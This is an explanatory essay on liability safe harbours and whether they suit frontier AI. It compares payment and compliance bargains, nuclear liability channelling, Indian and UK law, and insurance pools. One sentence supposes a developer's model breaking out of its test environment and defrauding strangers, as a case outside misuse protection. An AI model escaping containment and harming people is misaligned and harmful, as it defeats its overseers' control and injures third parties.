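# Liability safe harbours for developers of hazardous technology, and whether they could work for frontier AI

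## What a liability safe harbour is and what each side gives

A liability safe harbour is a rule that shields a party from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. Legislatures have written such protections for nuclear operators, vaccine makers, airlines and gun makers, and since 2025 American legislators have proposed them for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. People injured by the protected activity may recover less money, or none, so the public usually wants something in exchange, such as an audit, an insurance policy or a promise to pay without proof of fault. Whether a scheme is good depends on the terms of that exchange and on what the injured person could have won without the scheme.

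### The law that applies without a safe harbour

Without a safe harbour, an injured person relies on tort law, the rules for remedying harm that someone else wrongfully caused. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for the US Congress, lists its purposes as compensating the injured, deterring harmful conduct and punishing it. Most American tort law is state law, which judges developed case by case. A federal safe harbour must therefore pre-empt, or displace, state law. Otherwise, claimants can still sue under state law.

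Negligence is the ordinary ground for a claim. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by acting carelessly, and so caused an injury that the law recognises. Proving causation means showing that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them was direct enough, which typically means that the defendant could have anticipated the harm. Courts are also reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses such as lost revenue, so a business might not be compensated for much of the harm a faulty AI system could do to it.

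Strict liability makes a defendant liable for harm they caused, whether or not they were careless. Under product liability, its best-known American form, someone injured by a defective product can recover from the commercial seller by proving the defect, the injury and that one caused the other. An article in Lawfare favours this approach for AI because it focuses on the product instead of the developer's often opaque practices. However, it may not be available for AI. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, points out that US jurisdictions typically class standalone software as a service, not a product, although this may be starting to change. A claimant who has to sue for negligence instead must trace the harm through a chain of developers, deployers and users, and there is no settled standard of care for developers.

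A claimant who wins receives compensatory damages, which are meant to restore them to their position before the injury. These can include non-economic damages for harms such as pain and suffering. A court may add punitive damages for egregious conduct. Some states limit both non-economic and punitive damages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability*.

The value of any safe harbour depends on these rules. If most negligence suits against AI developers would fail anyway, a shield against them gives developers less, and takes less from victims, than it seems to. Grey (2025) makes this point in *Removing Torts* about the Covid-19 pandemic, when thirty states shielded businesses from suits over exposure to the virus. Grey argues that the shields were probably unnecessary because claimants would have struggled to prove causation. But if negligence suits are hard to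 win, a developer that agrees to pay without proof of fault gives up a strong legal position.

### Forms of protection, from strongest to weakest

Full immunity defeats a claim even if the claimant can prove the defendant was careless, though legislatures tend to leave exceptions. The PREP Act, a 2005 federal statute for public health emergencies, comes close to full immunity. The Congressional Research Service describes a single exception, for wilful misconduct, and a fund that can compensate victims if Congress puts money into it. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, also of 2005, protects gun makers when someone else misuses a gun. It has six exceptions, but claimants have generally succeeded with only one, which covers sellers who knowingly broke a related law, so the number of exceptions can be a misleading guide to how much liability remains. A milder variant raises the level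 of fault the claimant must prove. Several states do this for healthcare workers in an emergency, who remain liable only for gross negligence or worse.

A liability cap limits how much a liable party can be made to pay for one event, without changing whether the claimant has a case. Eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress limited the airlines' liability to the insurance they already had, about $1.5 billion each for American and United. It also set up a public fund for victims, who gave up the right to sue if they claimed from it. According to *Removing Torts*, 97% of those eligible used the fund and fewer than ninety people sued.

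An affirmative defence is a fact the defendant must prove, which defeats the claim even if the claimant has proved everything else. California's SB 813, as its sponsors had amended it by May 2025, would have given this defence in personal injury and property damage suits to AI developers certified by a private auditing body.

The weakest form of safe harbour is a rebuttable presumption, a fact the court assumes until the other side disproves it, such as that a developer took reasonable care. The claimant can still win the whole claim by producing evidence that disproves it. But when that evidence consists of training records and internal tests that the developer holds, and the claimant has poor access to them, a presumption may protect the developer almost as well as a defence. Presumptions can also work against the developer. Haykel suggests presuming the developer liable when an AI agent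 departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice, and AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes a Rhode Island bill, S0358, that combines near-strict liability with a presumption about mental state.

The order is only approximate. A successful affirmative defence wipes out the whole claim, whereas a high cap may never come into play.

### What the protected party gives in return

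Liability without fault is probably the largest thing a developer can offer, since the claimant no longer has to prove fault, which is the hardest part of the case. The developer would also waive some defences. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting the nuclear industry's scheme to AI and removing most defences based on the claimant's conduct or the developer's care. The developer could still argue that the claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage. The value of a waiver depends on local law. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a claimant who was even 1% at fault ordinarily recovers nothing, so a developer that waives this defence there gives up a complete defence to the claim.

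The third offer is financial security, meaning insurance or other funds the developer must hold so that it can pay claims. Without it, the developer might not have enough money after an accident to pay what it promised.

Developers can also offer disclosure or inspection. The RISE Act, a federal bill of 2025, would have required developers to publish documentation on their systems' training data, limitations and failure modes in return for immunity for errors the systems made when used by doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals. A developer that accepts inspection lets an outside body examine its practices and risks losing its certificate. Both may prevent accidents, and published documents may later serve as evidence, but neither disclosure nor inspection compensates people whom the system still injures.

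### Two bargains that share the name

Proposals for AI safe harbours fall into two groups, which could be called the payment bargain and the compliance bargain. The two have nearly opposite consequences for victims.

In the payment bargain, the developer accepts liability that is certain but limited. Trout's version covers "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. The developer would be strictly liable for them up to a cap and would have to carry insurance. It would also be the only party liable, which nuclear lawyers call channelling. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) restates the proposal for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. Taking care makes such an event less likely, but the developer must still pay if one happens.

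In the compliance bargain, the developer follows rules and is protected from liability in return. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out a scheme in which a government commission licenses private bodies to write safety and security standards. A developer that opts in and undergoes a yearly audit is protected from all tort liability for other people's misuse of its models. It loses this protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the private body can withdraw the protection for non-compliance. SB 813 and Illinois's SB 3444, a later bill for frontier developers, are also compliance bargains.

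Suppose a fraudster uses a certified model to steal $5 billion, and both schemes apply to the theft. Under the payment bargain, the victims collect from the developer's insurer, up to the cap, however good the developer's safeguards were. Under the compliance bargain, they can sue the fraudster.

Both proposals are called safe harbours, but they mostly address different harms. Ball's protects developers only against liability for misuse, so OpenAI could still be sued if one of its models broke out of its test environment and began defrauding strangers. Trout's addresses catastrophes. Its possible criteria for a critical occurrence include chemical, biological and nuclear threats, so a terrorist who got help from a certified model would fall under both schemes. The developer would then owe billions under Trout's scheme and nothing under Ball's. A legislature could adopt both, but it would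 have to decide which applies in such cases.

Both bargains differ from a regulatory sandbox, which lets a company try out a product for a limited period under a regulator's supervision, with some regulatory requirements or penalties relaxed. A sandbox need not change what the company owes to people it injures. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, spares sandbox participants administrative fines if they follow the agreed plan in good faith, but leaves them liable for damage to third parties.

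The protection of online intermediaries is closer in kind. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields platforms from liability for material that their users post. It resembles Ball's proposal in covering what other people do with a service, but a platform does not have to pass an audit or buy insurance to qualify. It also fits generative AI badly, because a model produces its output and does not merely host someone else's. (The term has one further use. NTIA's *Liability rules and standards*, from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes that a safe harbour may shelter an independent researcher instead of an AI company.)

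### The judgment-proof problem

Much of the argument about caps depends on the fact that no firm can pay more than it has, with or without a safe harbour. A judgment-proof party cannot pay the damages a court could award, so they do not fully deter it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave the standard analysis. Let *x* be the cost of the care a firm takes, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, *L* the loss and *y* the firm's assets. Society is best off when *x + p(x)L* is as small as possible. Under strict liability and without insurance, a risk-neutral firm instead minimises *x + p(x)y* whenever *y* is less than *L*. A liability cap below *y* replaces *y* in the firm's calculation.

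Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. A precaution costing $0.3 billion a year would halve that chance.

| Amount at stake | Expected yearly loss without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (society) | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $10 billion (the firm, with no cap or a $10 billion cap) | $0.1 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.05 billion |
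| $1 billion (the firm, with a $1 billion cap) | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |

The precaution is worthwhile for society because it would cost $300 million and save $500 million. The firm declines it because its own saving would be only $50 million. A $10 billion liability cap would not change this, since the firm could not pay more than that anyway. A $1 billion cap would cut the firm's saving to $5 million, which would also remove its reason to take much cheaper precautions. For example, spending $20 million a year to halve the risk would no longer be worthwhile for the firm, as it was before the cap.

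The type of liability matters too. Under strict liability, the firm would need $60 billion at stake before the precaution paid for itself. Under negligence, it would need only $30 billion, provided that courts treated the precaution as part of reasonable care. This is because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing under negligence, whereas under strict liability the precaution only halves its chance of owing damages. In Shavell's model, negligence generally leads a thinly funded firm to take proper care at a lower level of assets than strict liability does. The model assumes that courts judge care correctly, which is a strong assumption for frontier AI. Still, strict liability makes compensation more certain without automatically making firms more careful.

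Leaving aside legal costs and reputation, full immunity is worth at most $0.1 billion a year to this firm, so it would not opt in to a voluntary safe harbour that required a $0.3 billion precaution.

Compulsory insurance is the obvious remedy. Full cover would cost about $1 billion a year at a fair price, or $0.5 billion with the precaution in place, so the firm would now spend $0.3 billion on the precaution to save $0.5 billion in premiums. This works only if the insurer can observe the precaution and adjust the premium for it. Otherwise the premium stays the same whatever the firm does, and because the firm's own $10 billion is no longer at risk, it may take less care than if it were uninsured. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements may shut out firms with few assets whose activity would have been worthwhile. Trout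 accepts a cap only if it is well above what the developer could pay and insurance covers the difference. On the figures here, that means a fully insured cap of more than $60 billion.

### The usual case for and against

Supporters first argue that a safe harbour protects investment. Ball warns that without one, judges and juries with no special expertise would write the first real standards for frontier AI, in whatever order cases arrived, and that a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. Claimants also have reason to sue the richest company involved rather than the most culpable one. Ball compares AI developers to telephone and electricity companies, which are not liable in tort for crimes their customers commit using the service. The comparison is strongest for ordinary uses of a general tool, and weaker when a developer could have detected and refused a particular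 dangerous request.

One argument for limiting liability is that it makes risks easier to insure. An insurer can more easily price a known maximum liability, and if only one party is liable, it does not have to set aside capacity for several policies on the same accident. By the 1980s, uncertainty about tort liability had left vaccine and aircraft makers, day-care providers and municipalities unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all.

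Another possible benefit is certainty for victims. Ball cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort litigation, compared with about 85% under the federal vaccine injury programme. This is a good argument for the payment bargain or a compensation fund, but not for a compliance scheme that removes the lawsuit without providing another source of money.

Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that tort liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because what they find may be used against them. A safe harbour that rewards disclosure might offset this.

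The main objection to a safe harbour is that it weakens deterrence, as the $1 billion cap in the example shows. Lawsuits also expose substandard conduct, and limiting them can leave it hidden. After Congress steered the victims of 11 September away from the courts, a national commission became the main public inquiry. It made forty-one recommendations on national security but, according to *Removing Torts*, did not specifically address the airline industry's failures. Another objection is that victims may go unpaid, as under the state Covid shields, which removed negligence claims and put nothing in their place.

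The remaining objection is that a safe harbour is a hidden subsidy. In the example, the firm's limited assets already leave other people carrying an expected $0.9 billion of loss a year. A $1 billion cap moves another $0.09 billion onto them, and no government budget records either sum. A low cap on its own enlarges the subsidy, but a cap combined with enough compulsory insurance can shrink it, because most of the subsidy comes from the firm's limited assets and exists without any statute. The subsidy also affects which projects go ahead. Even without a cap, the firm will run a project that earns it $0.2 billion a year and causes $1 billion of expected harm, because it bears only $0.1 billion of that harm.

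Grey argues that legislatures should start with a presumption against immunity. Before granting it, a legislature should identify the public interest at stake, establish how seriously lawsuits threaten the industry, and examine how immunity would affect deterrence and compensation. It should then tailor any protection to weaken both as little as possible. Grey finds that Congress accepted the airlines' warnings without question in 2001, and that the states did little to investigate whether businesses needed protection from Covid lawsuits.

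## Deciding who is liable: nuclear operators and their suppliers

A legislature has to decide who is liable for an accident before it sets a cap or requires insurance. A nuclear plant has an operator, usually an electricity company, but the reactor designer, a maintenance firm or the maker of a single valve may cause an accident. Most countries with nuclear power hold the operator solely liable, even when a supplier was at fault. The reasons date from the 1950s, when American companies were allowed to build reactors but most were unwilling to.

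### Why companies held back

In the 1940s the US government hired private companies to build and run its nuclear weapons plants. They could not buy ordinary insurance against nuclear accidents, so the government promised to cover their losses. Brown (2021), in *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*, traces American nuclear liability law to these promises. (Brown wrote the history for a group of nuclear contractors, who benefit from the law.)

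The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and run reactors, but left them unsure who would pay for an accident. An electricity company that built a reactor would have risked everything it owned. The reactor's maker was arguably worse off. It would earn the price of one reactor and lose control of it on delivery, but would risk the assets of all its other businesses for as long as the plant ran. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of civilian nuclear power, estimated that the worst accident near a major city could cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 serious injuries and about $7 billion of property damage, according to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*.

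Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act. The Act required plant operators to carry some private insurance and committed the government to cover up to a further $500 million per accident. Claimants could recover no more than the total. Suppliers got the same protection as operators. Previously, government contractors had negotiated a separate indemnity at each tier of the supply chain, so the wording of a subcontractor's contract determined both its protection and the money available to its victims.

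Under this bargain, the companies got a cap on their liability and the public got a guaranteed fund, but claimants still had to prove their case under state law.

It is unclear how much the Act reduced the industry's hesitation. By 1964 only thirteen plants were running, and they supplied less than 1% of the country's electricity. According to EBSCO, companies still thought reactors too expensive, and took part on a wider scale only after Congress also funded research, waived charges for leasing fuel and helped with construction costs. Brown provides better evidence that suppliers take liability seriously. When the US Department of Energy later paid for safety work on Soviet-designed reactors but would not indemnify the contractors, several turned the work down.

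### The American method: anyone can be sued, one fund pays

The United States channels only the cost of liability to the operator, and leaves other companies open to lawsuits. Lawyers call this economic channelling.

After a release, a resident can sue anyone who may have caused it, including the operator, the reactor designer and the valve maker. Since 1988 a federal court has been able to hear all the claims from one accident, but most of the liability rules still come from the state where the accident happened. The resident therefore has to prove a case against the chosen defendant, for example that the operator was negligent or that the valve was defective. If the resident wins, the operator's insurance and the industry funds behind it pay, even if the defendant was the valve maker, because the cover extends to anyone legally liable for the accident. Brown calls this the "omnibus" feature.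 One cap limits the defendants' combined liability.

The weakness of this method is that claimants may be unable to get compensation even when the money is available. Some states might require proof of negligence, and others might give people too little time to sue over a cancer that appears years later. Congress considered this problem in 1966, but there was strong resistance to replacing state law with a federal tort for nuclear accidents. It compromised by having companies waive certain defences if an accident is serious enough. The companies agree to the waiver in their insurance policies and indemnity agreements, so state law stays formally intact.

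The waiver applies only to an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now licenses civilian plants, decides whether an accident qualifies, and no court can review its decision. The accident must meet two tests, one for how much radioactive material or radiation left the site and one for the harm done. The harm test is met if five or more people off the site die or go to hospital with radiation injuries within thirty days.

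Once the NRC declares such an occurrence, a defendant can no longer argue that:

- the claimant was careless or knowingly accepted the risk
- the defendant is immune because it is a charity or a public body
- an event that nobody could have foreseen was the real cause
- the claimant missed a short state deadline for suing.

The claimant then has to show only that the accident caused the injury. That can still be difficult, since a cancer caused by radiation may look like any other cancer.

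The NRC has ruled only once on whether an accident qualifies, after Three Mile Island in 1979, and found that it did not. The operator's cover applied anyway, because it does not depend on a declaration. But the waiver has never helped a claimant against a licensed plant, and someone injured in a smaller accident has a harder case to prove than someone injured in a catastrophe. A drafter who copies the waiver would need to decide where to set the threshold and whether a regulator's decision on it should be final.

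### The Paris and Vienna conventions: only the operator can be sued

Most other countries with nuclear power use legal channelling, which makes the operator the only party liable to victims. The rule spread through two treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960, which covers mainly western European countries, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to countries worldwide.

Under either treaty, the resident sues the operator, or its insurer if national law allows, normally in the country where the accident happened. The operator is strictly liable, so the resident has to prove only the damage and its cause. If the resident sues the valve maker instead, the court must reject the claim, however careless the valve maker was. The operator has few defences, and the main one is that war or insurrection caused the accident.

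After paying compensation, the operator may want to recover the money from the supplier. The conventions allow this, known as a right of recourse, in two situations: where a written contract expressly provides for it, and where an individual meant to cause the damage. In the second case, the operator can pursue only that individual, who is unlikely to have much money.

Suppliers have good reason to prefer the convention rule. Under the American rule, they may still have to defend a lawsuit and hand over internal documents, and a court may find their product defective. The American rule also gives them less protection abroad. When Congress extended the Act to some foreign accidents in 1962, the responsible committee could only hope that foreign courts would respect the cap. Courts in countries that have joined a convention, by contrast, must apply its terms.

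One difference for the public is that a claim against a strictly liable operator is likely to reveal less than a suit against a supplier, because nobody needs to prove what went wrong. A suit against a supplier may reveal how a dangerous part passed inspection.

Neither kind of channelling requires a cap on what the liable party owes. Finland, Germany, Japan and Switzerland all have unlimited nuclear liability, according to Brown.

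### The case for a single liable party

When only one party is liable, victims can claim without first working out which of perhaps dozens of companies caused the accident, and suppliers do not spend years blaming one another in court.

The insurance argument is at least as important. Suppose insurers will risk at most $500 million on one reactor accident. If the operator and four suppliers each buy a policy, the insurers have to allow for claims on all five, and might sell each company only $100 million of cover. If only the valve maker is then found liable, insurance would pay victims at most $100 million, whereas a single policy covering the whole accident could pay them up to $500 million.

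Making the operator liable is also sensible because it holds the licence, sees the whole plant and can shut it down, whereas a valve maker may not know how the operator maintains the valve.

### Whether suppliers still take care

Critics of channelling object that a supplier that will never pay for an accident has less reason to prevent one. Defenders reply that contracts and regulation make up for the lost incentive.

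An operator can use contracts to make suppliers take more care, by insisting on tests, warranties and a right of recourse, but it will pay only for as much care as benefits it. Suppose better testing of a valve would lower the chance of a serious accident by one in a thousand over the plant's life. The accident would destroy a $5 billion plant and do $20 billion of damage outside it, so the testing is worth $25 million to society. But if the operator's liability insurance costs the same whichever valve it buys, the testing is worth only $5 million to the operator, the expected saving on its own plant. It would pay $2 million for the testing but not $10 million. An operator may also be unable to get the terms it wants from a reactor maker with few competitors.

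Regulation has to fill the gap. For example, American suppliers of safety-related parts must report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, and the NRC can fine directors and responsible officers who knowingly fail to do so. Congress faced the same choice over the Department of Energy's contractors in 1988. Brown recounts that it rejected a proposal by some members to let the government recover its payments from contractors who had behaved badly, and increased civil and criminal penalties instead. It also kept cover in place for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. An attempt in the House to make contractors more accountable failed in 2005.

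Regulators can impose fines without waiting for an accident, which is an advantage over lawsuits. But a fine deters bad work only if the regulator can recognise it, and the fine may be tiny compared with the harm. The reply to the objection is therefore fairly strong for valves, which engineers know how to test, and weaker for a product whose faults nobody yet knows how to find.

### India's experiment with supplier liability

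India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 made the operator liable without fault, as the conventions do, but let it recover from suppliers in more cases. Indians still remembered the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, at a plant controlled by an American company, when Parliament passed the act. In addition to the two usual grounds for recourse, section 17(b) covered accidents that resulted from a supplier's act, including the supply of equipment with "patent or latent defects" or substandard services, as The Indian Express' *Why SHANTI Act's nuclear liability limits are under Supreme Court scrutiny* explains.

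American and French reactor companies objected. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act*, a law firm's summary, describes suppliers' exposure as open-ended and calls it a key reason for foreign companies' reluctance to enter the market. Recourse was limited, however, because an operator could recover only what it had paid. PRS Legislative Research's *Summary SHANTI Bill 2025* gives the operator's liability limit for most reactors as 15 billion rupees, well under $200 million at recent exchange rates. Suppliers were probably more worried about section 46, which preserved claims under other laws. The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill promises peace for nuclear suppliers* describes the section as allowing tort claims against operators, and suppliers feared that victims could use it to sue them too. The Indian government said in 2015 that victims could not, but a court might have disagreed. An insurance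 pool launched that year did not persuade the suppliers, which *Back in Play*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes to the cost of the insurance and the liability that remained.

India's experience is decent evidence that suppliers care about recourse, but it doesn't prove that recourse kept them out. Russia's state-owned Rosatom kept building reactors at Kudankulam. Westinghouse, the main American candidate, filed for bankruptcy in 2017 after cost overruns in the United States, and the bankruptcy would have delayed its plans under any liability law. It is also unclear whether section 17(b) made suppliers more careful, because the American and French companies that objected to the section built no reactors in India under it.

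In December 2025 Parliament gave the vendors most of what they wanted. *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act* (2025), or SHANTI Act, keeps the operator liable without proof of fault. Section 16 allows recourse only where a written contract expressly provides for it or an individual intended the damage. A defective part is no longer enough. Energetica India's *India's SHANTI Act* notes that this effectively brings India into line with the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, a 1997 treaty with liability rules much like those of Paris and Vienna. (That treaty has a special clause that lets the United States keep economic channelling.)

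The new Act keeps the 2010 Act's system for handling claims. A government-appointed claims commissioner, or a commission for larger accidents, must decide each application within three months, and the award is final. The operator pays up to a limit that depends on the size of the reactor, and the government is liable for damage above that limit.

CSIS describes the operator's liability as exclusive, but the Act is less clear on this than the conventions are. Sections 11 to 16 make the operator liable but do not state that nobody else is. A supplier would probably rely on section 81, which stops civil courts from hearing any matter that the claims bodies have power to decide. The Act does not make clear whether this covers a victim's claim against a supplier such as a valve maker.

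Opponents argue that the Act weakens suppliers' incentive to prioritise safety. Rathore (2026), in *Shared Liability*, argues that section 17(b) encouraged safety because suppliers knew they were financially accountable. A former civil servant and five scientists have asked the Supreme Court to strike the Act down, claiming that it will encourage suppliers to cut corners (The Telegraph India, *SC lens on private role in nuclear projects, petition raises safety concerns*). The judges have seemed reluctant to question Parliament's decision to limit liability, but they have asked the government whether the Act prevents constitutional courts from awarding fair compensation (The Indian Express, *Are courts precluded from granting fair compensation for nuclear mishaps*). If the Act does not prevent this, its liability limits may be less certain than investors hoped.

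The government is relying on regulation to replace section 17(b). Draft rules of August 2026 set out responsibilities for suppliers, manufacturers and technology developers, according to Mondaq's *India's Electricity Sector Quarterly Round-Up July-September 2026*. A foreign reactor design would need approval from its home regulator and would have to be already operating somewhere, according to Business Standard's *Nuclear draft rules set safety norms for private operators*. These conditions make an untested design less likely, but they do less to prevent faulty parts, such as a bad batch of valves, in a proven design.

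It is too early to say whether the change will bring foreign reactors to India. The Act takes effect only on dates the government notifies, and the 2010 Act stays in force until its replacement starts. In August 2026 the government was still consulting on the rules, and Financial Express' *From 8.78 GW to 100 GW* reported that the government would consider licence applications only once the rules were final. The New Indian Express' *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (2026) reported that the American nuclear industry was preparing detailed comments on the drafts, which at least suggests renewed interest.

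### One defective valve under four laws

Suppose a valve with a hidden casting flaw sticks open at a privately owned nuclear plant, and the resulting release contaminates a nearby town. The operator maintained the valve properly and could not have found the flaw. The contract between the operator and the valve maker does not mention recourse.

| | United States | Paris Convention | India, 2010 Act | India, 2025 Act |
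|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can residents sue the valve maker? | Yes | No | Disputed (section 46) | Probably not (section 81) |
| Must they prove fault or a defect? | Usually, unless the NRC declares an extraordinary nuclear occurrence | No | No | No |
| Who pays them first? | The operator's cover, whoever loses the case | The operator or its insurer | The operator or its insurer | The operator or its insurer |
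| Can the operator recover from the valve maker? | No, because the same cover protects both | No | Yes | No |

The American residents have the most complicated case. The operator was careful, so a negligence claim against it would probably fail. Their better claim is against the valve maker, for selling a defective product. If they win, the money comes from the operator's cover, so they have to prove the valve maker's responsibility to collect from a fund the valve maker did not pay for. If the NRC declares an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, they have a much easier claim against the operator.

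Under the Paris Convention and both Indian laws, the residents have to show that the release damaged their health or property, but they do not have to prove anything about the valve. The operator then pays them, up to any limit on its liability. The two Indian laws differ only in whether the operator can recover that money from the valve maker. Under the 2010 Act it can, so the valve maker needs enough insurance or assets to cover the claim. Under the 2025 Act the operator and its insurer bear the loss.

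A recourse clause in the contract would change the last row for the Paris Convention and the 2025 Act, so a supplier's liability under them depends largely on what its customer could negotiate. Under either regime, if an employee of the valve maker had sabotaged the valve, the operator could also seek compensation from that employee, who would be very unlikely to have enough money to cover the cost of contaminating a town.

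### Self-driving vehicles in Britain

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a related idea to an AI system. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if a company takes responsibility for how it drives. That company, which may be the manufacturer or a software developer, must have a good reputation and sound finances, and must make sure the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally.

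The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the self-driving feature is on, that person generally cannot be guilty of an offence arising from how the vehicle drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The immunity does not cover other duties, such as insuring the vehicle or keeping it roadworthy. It also ends if the vehicle signals the person to take over and the time allowed runs out.

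This immunity is from criminal prosecution and does not determine who compensates an injured pedestrian. If the vehicle breaks traffic law, the company is not prosecuted in the driver's place, but the regulator can fine it, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information from the regulator, or giving it false information, is a crime for which senior managers can also be liable.

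Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim, who does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. This gives victims the main benefit of nuclear channelling, a single party that pays them promptly. But suppliers can still face claims afterwards, as they could under India's 2010 Act. That is easier to accept for cars, because one crash does far less damage than a reactor accident and an insurer can cover the loss while it pursues the manufacturer.

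The 2024 Act received royal assent that May, but most of the scheme depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the scheme fully in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots of self-driving taxis and buses from spring 2026.

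## Setting the limit and securing the money: nuclear plants and space launches

Naming a liable party helps victims only if that party can pay. A legislature therefore has to choose a sum and make sure someone holds the money. Under American law, the sum for nuclear plants depends on how much cover insurers will sell and how much the industry can afford. For commercial space launches, it depends mainly on how much damage the regulator thinks a particular launch could do.

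### The operator's policy and the industry pool

The Price-Anderson Act requires two layers of cover for any reactor that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity, which includes every commercial reactor now running in the United States.

The first layer is private insurance. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the operator must insure each site for $500 million, regardless of how many reactors it has. A single group of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, sells this cover, and the average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site. If a site used up its whole policy once every 330 years, the premiums would only just cover the payouts and leave nothing for expenses or smaller claims, so insurers presumably expect such an accident less often than that.

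The second layer is a pool that the industry funds itself. If an accident does more than $500 million of damage, the owners of every large reactor in the country owe an equal share of the excess for each reactor, up to about $158 million. This payment is called a retrospective premium because it is owed only after an accident. The pool covers 95 reactors, 94 of them operating and one closed (at San Onofre in California), so the owners could owe about $15 billion in total. If a court finds that this may not be enough, they can also owe a 5% surcharge. The two layers add up to about $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with the surcharge.

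An owner can owe at most about $24.7 million per reactor a year for any one accident, so the pool can raise only about $2.3 billion a year and would need seven years to pay in full. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that the yearly limit protects owners from a crippling bill but could delay payments to the public.

The system also depends on members being able to pay after an accident, so Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires each operator to show the NRC every year how it would raise the money. An operator can use a surety bond, a letter of credit, a loan facility or government securities in escrow, or submit certified accounts showing that it could raise the cash within three months. The government in effect guarantees each member's credit. If an operator still fails to pay, the NRC can pay for it, take a lien on all its property to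 try to recover the money, and eventually terminate its licence.

Nobody has yet had to find out how well this works, because no American accident has exhausted the operator's own insurance.

### Who would pay for three accidents

Suppose one reactor has an accident and courts uphold all the claims.

| Damage to the public | Operator's insurers pay | Industry pool pays | Left for Congress to consider |
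|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion (about $47 million per reactor) | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $500 million | About $15.8 billion with the surcharge (about $166 million per reactor) | About $83.7 billion |

After the $300 million accident, the insurers pay everything, and no other nuclear company contributes.

Other companies would pay most of the cost of the $5 billion accident. Owners owe $47 million for each reactor they have, including the damaged one, spread over two years. A company with ten reactors elsewhere would owe about $474 million for an accident it had no part in. Every owner therefore has a reason to worry about how its competitors run their plants. But the share is the same for each reactor whatever its safety record, so the retrospective premium does little to reward an owner for being more careful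 than others.

After the $100 billion accident, victims can count on about 16% of their losses. Neither the operator nor anyone else in the industry owes them more. Congress has committed itself only to deciding whether further relief is necessary. The Act sets out special procedures for that decision but, as the Congressional Research Service points out, doesn't specify where the money would come from. Until Congress acts, claimants must share the existing fund. To stop the earliest claims from draining it, a federal court must approve a plan for prioritizing claims before payouts can exceed 15% of the fund.

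The Congressional Research Service calculates that releases from three reactors at the same site would raise the limit to $47.8 billion, because each reactor would trigger its own call on the pool. The site would still have only one $500 million policy, and owners elsewhere could owe almost $500 million for each reactor they own. On this reading, counting the releases as one event or three changes the limit by more than $31 billion, so a cap "per event" needs a careful definition of an event.

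### How the industry replaced the government

An industry pool would have been useless in 1957 because there was hardly any nuclear industry to pay into it. The government therefore originally added $500 million of cover to only $60 million of private insurance. The $560 million total reflected what insurers and Congress were willing to provide, and was less than a twelfth of the property damage in the Atomic Energy Commission's worst case.

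Congress introduced the retrospective premium in 1975, at $5 million per reactor. As more plants opened, the pool of these premiums and a growing amount of private insurance replaced the government's share. For large reactors that share was gone by 1982, though the limit was still $560 million. In 1988 Congress raised the maximum premium to $63 million, which made the pool many times larger without restoring government money.

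Since then the two layers have grown for different reasons. The Act requires operators to buy as much primary insurance as the market offers, so the insurers in effect set the required amount. InsuranceNewsNet's *NRC Issues Final Rule to Increase Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability* records that they revise it at irregular intervals. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must then adopt the new amount under the Act, so the NRC did not ask for public comment when it rose from $450 million to $500 million.

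The retrospective premium follows consumer prices instead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2003) set it at $95.8 million, and the NRC (2023) raised it to $158,026,000 in the fourth of the inflation adjustments required by law at least every five years. Each reactor's contribution has stayed about the same in real terms, but the number of reactors has fallen. The Congressional Research Service (2018) counted 102 in the pool, three of them closed, and noted that the NRC can release a closed reactor once its spent fuel has cooled enough. Seven fewer reactors means about $1.1 billion less in the pool at today's rates, although the worst accident at the remaining plants would be as bad as before.

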